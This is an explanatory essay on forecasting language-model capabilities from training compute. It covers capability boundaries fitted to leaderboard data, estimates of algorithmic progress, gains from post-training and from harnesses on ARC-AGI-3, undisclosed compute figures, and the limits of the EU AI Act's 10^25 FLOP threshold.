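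| Compute (FLOPs) | Ability, Llama 2 | Ability, other family | Llama 2 compute needed to match the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.9 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10^25 |

The other family is about eight times as efficient at 10^22 FLOPs but no more efficient at 10^25. A forecaster who measured its advantage on small models and assumed the same advantage at larger scales would overestimate how well its large models perform.

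The team fitted its formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs) and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. The abilities predicted the 30 models' scores much better than training compute did. For the two arithmetic tasks, the team had to cut the compute limit to a quarter, because many models within the usual limit already had nearly perfect scores.

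The method also works when only the developer knows the training compute. The team used the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model must take many actions in a row. The predictions were accurate, but they were tested on few models, because the held-out set was only the top tenth of models on each collection.

These predictions need the target model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. The method is therefore good at predicting the result of a resource-intensive test from less demanding ones, but a developer planning a model doesn't have those scores yet. They would have to extrapolate the trend from smaller models in the same family, which they can't do if they change the training recipe for the next generation.

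### The best scores reached at each level of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how well the best models do at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. Most of these models are post-trained versions of a smaller number of base models. The analysis uses only the base model's pretraining compute, so all versions of one base model have the same compute value.

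For each benchmark, the team fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute and called it a capability boundary. Ordinary curve fitting treats errors above and below the line alike, which puts the line through the middle of the points. The team instead used a smoothed version of pinball loss. With this loss, a model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the total error as a model the same distance below it. The best fit then leaves about 2% of the models above the curve. Its shape is a sigmoid in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

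boundary = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

y₀ is the lowest level and H is the height of the rise. The team did not allow β to be negative, so the boundary can never fall as compute increases. A more flexible curve fitted about equally well and predicted later models slightly worse. At 10^24 FLOPs, the boundaries were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 82.8% |
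| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with more answer options | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% |

To test whether the boundaries hold for newer models, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. It fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models above the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On the mathematics test, more newer models than intended scored above the boundary, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval.

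A margin of two points is generous when the target is 2%, since anywhere from none to twice the intended share of models could be above the line. A flat line that ignores compute also did fairly well by this measure, with an average error on later models of 3.6 points across the six tests, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's pinball loss, which also reflects how far scores are from the line, was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

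The team also tested each boundary only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the forecasts apply to later models but not to larger amounts of compute, and the extrapolation factor is no more than 1. The results are evidence that later open models rarely did much better than the best earlier ones with similar compute. They don't show that the curve can predict the scores of a model trained with ten times as much compute.

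The additional models extend the comparison to March 2026. On most tests, the best new scores were still below the old leaderboard boundaries. Mathematics was again the main exception, and its boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end.

When the team grouped models by parameters and date instead of compute, the estimated 98th percentile on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these small models may have used a lot of compute, since training 13 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Even so, the 53.9% in the table is probably much too low for models trained with current methods, because it comes from a single fit to all the periods together.

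### Why a boundary is not a forecast for one model

Suppose 500 post-trained models have base models trained with about 10^24 FLOPs, and the boundary on a mathematics test is 54%. About ten of the 500 score above that, but the median might be only 20%. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOPs gets one base model and a limited number of attempts at post-training it. Predicting 54% for that developer would assume that its model will outscore about 98% of the 500.

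The boundary describes only the models that people happened to release and test. Zhang and colleagues point out that the true limit could be higher if a better recipe is rare in their data, and that a new kind of model could raise it.

The percentile also depends on which models are in the collection. If hobbyists uploaded another 500 low-scoring variants at the same compute, the top 2% would contain 20 models instead of 10. The boundary would drop to about the twentieth-best score, even though developers could still achieve the same scores as before.

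A developer who can afford a very large training run can usually also afford better data and more post-training, and the curve counts the gains from these as gains from compute. Someone who only increased the size of the run might therefore gain less than the curve predicts.

A boundary is more useful for checking whether a plan is realistic. If a company expects 70% on GPQA from 10^24 FLOPs, a boundary of 42% means almost no developer in the data has come close to 70% with that much compute, so the company should be able to say what it will do differently.

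### Better data and better algorithms

One difference between model families is their training data. The families that Ruan and colleagues studied include StarCoder, trained specifically on code, and Phi, trained on synthetic text. Each family has its own line relating compute to ability. Forecasting from loss instead of compute doesn't solve the problem, because models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities.

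Training data that includes the test questions can also raise a model's score without making the model any better. Zhang's team checked for this using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models released after the competition could have been trained on its questions, so the team tested whether they did better on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would suggest. Across 90 models there was a small difference in that direction, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.15), so the result is inconclusive.

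Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same performance from less compute, but researchers disagree widely about its speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the reduction in compute at 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compares leading models with later ones that matched their abilities using less compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. Ho's team had few examples and calls the method quite unreliable.

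Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gathers several other estimates and finds they differ by an order of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for language models, converted to yearly factors.

| What researchers compared | Kind of compute | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | Training | 1.1× |
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 2.7× (1.8 to 6.3) |
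| Open models with equal GPQA scores, 2024–2025 | Use, inferred from prices | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Later models matching earlier leading ones | Training | About 10× (median) |

The choice of rate matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster applies a law fitted to models from two years ago to a new model. At 1.1× a year, the new model should perform like an old one trained with 1.2 times as much compute. The multiple rises to about 7 at 2.7× a year and to 100 at 10×.

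A single yearly figure may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares current methods with LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, and finds that the reduction in compute depends on scale. At a loss that a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOPs, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the factor was nearly 7,000. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that reduction, and most of the rest comes from Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and tokens.

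Better algorithms can therefore change both a family's starting score and how quickly its scores rise with compute, as in the invented example with Llama 2. A developer who tests a new method on small models might see almost no benefit, even though the method would help a lot at full scale.

The boundaries barely moved on four tests, which is hard to reconcile with yearly compute savings of 2.7×. If those savings applied to every task, models should have needed much less compute to reach the same scores by the end of the period Zhang's data covers. Over-training may explain part of the discrepancy, because a heavily over-trained run can need about 2.7 times as much compute as a balanced one to reach the same loss. A shift that large would offset about a year of savings in exchange for models that take less compute to run. The boundary test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a modest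 shift.

### Post-training

Post-training helps much more on some tests than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Pretrained models with more compute also often scored lower than those with less, while the best post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently.

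OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

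Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance from about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With these methods, a developer could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is rough because the data are limited and the estimate varies between benchmarks.

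OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while competitors were catching up. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If pretraining compute had kept growing a hundredfold per generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs.

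Anyone forecasting GPT-5 from pretraining compute alone would have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5. But developers can't keep getting such gains from post-training with so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then take as much compute as larger pretraining runs. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

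All these comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI may well have used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It is also unclear what counts as a model's training compute. If a large model writes training text for a small one, for example, a forecaster has to decide whether to count the large model's training compute as part of the small one's.

### Compute and software at use

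A trained model's score also depends on how people run it. Codex, for example, solved more than twice as many HumanEval problems with a hundred attempts as with one. Ruan and colleagues studied two other ways to use more compute on GSM8K. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With self-consistency, it does this several times (five in their tests) and gives the most common answer. Chain-of-thought helped stronger models considerably more than weaker ones, while the benefit of self-consistency grew less with scale.

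The software around a model can matter as much as the amount of compute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A program called a harness connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's current flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Users can also set how much the model reasons.

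| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

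Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. More compute doesn't explain the gap, because the 99.9% run cost less. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Presumably a model that loses access to its earlier reasoning has to repeat it.

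The effect isn't unique to Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

These differences can distort a trend line. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is still very large, but a forecaster who used the 99.9% figure would have overstated it by 37 points that came from the harness.

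### Missing compute figures

Adjusting for all these differences would be easier if developers disclosed their training compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public evidence on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had an estimate.

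The gap is worst where forecasters most need data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Costa found time horizons for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a compute estimate. Those seven differ in developer, training method and date, so a line fitted to them couldn't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

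Ignoring the missing systems would bias the result, because developers have become more secretive as models have improved. A law fitted to disclosed models therefore mainly describes open and older ones. Zhang's boundaries have this limitation, since nearly all the models they are based on are open.

METR's time horizons, which measure capability, also made up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, not counting release dates. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, all 52 measurements share the error. Costa chose the systems for an attempted forecast and doesn't claim that they represent all releases, so 19 out of 27 isn't an estimate of how many closed models lack compute figures. The paper is also a preprint by a single author. But the finding that very few systems have both measurements requires little interpretation.

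A developer with a fixed recipe can still forecast from its own small models, but an outsider has to work with a wide range. If a rival's pretraining compute is uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and its post-training might be equivalent to multiplying that compute by anything from 1 to 10, the model could perform like one trained with anywhere from a third to 30 times the outsider's central estimate. In the invented example of Apple's law with an exponent of 0.2, where 10^21 FLOPs gives a score of 50%, that range of compute corresponds to scores from about 42% to 70%.

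### The EU's compute threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs in total. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Llama 3's flagship model exceeds the threshold, with about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, while Chinchilla used about a seventeenth of the threshold.

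A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption based on compute can be wrong in both directions. A developer can argue that its model lacks the presumed capabilities despite the compute, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model that used less. Annex XIII lists other criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output.

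The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training starts. A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer knows roughly how much compute the training run will take. The Act's *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that large training runs need planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

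Compute is also easier to define than capability. If the law had used a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been below the threshold with one harness and above it with the other. Compute is a poor guide to an exact score, but it is still related to capability. Zhang's boundaries rise with compute, and larger models still do clearly better on tests of knowledge. Secrecy is less of a problem for regulators than for forecasters, because the AI Office can request documents on the computing resources a developer used.

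The Act's explanatory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks, but training compute often isn't one. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOPs of pretraining and ordinary post-training might perform no better than one with 2 × 10^24 and the newer methods. The first is over the threshold, while the second is at about a fifth of it. The Act counts post-training compute, but it counts each operation equally, and an operation in post-training may contribute far more than one in pretraining.

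The same problem arises when a company modifies someone else's model. The European Commission generally treats the company as responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In Epoch AI's example, post-training that uses a tenth of the compute of pretraining improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A company could make a model much more capable this way while staying below the limit, as long as the model hadn't already had similar post-training. Compute that users need to run the model doesn't count as training compute.

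A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by 2.7 times a year, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP models with 10^24 FLOP in a little over two years. It would take one year if the compute needed fell by 10 times a year, and more than two decades if it fell by 1.1 times. The Commission must adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the evidence on algorithms is too uncertain to say by how much.

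It isn't even clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and by that definition the threshold should rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, the largest runs use 25 times as much, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOPs may no longer be close to the most advanced.

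The threshold makes most sense as a quick way to decide which models to examine first. If it wrongly flags a model, the developer has to do some paperwork and gets a chance to argue its case. But a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the extra rules unless the Commission notices it, which it can't do from compute figures. The Commission would have to test smaller models too, with good post-training and a harness that brings out their full capabilities.
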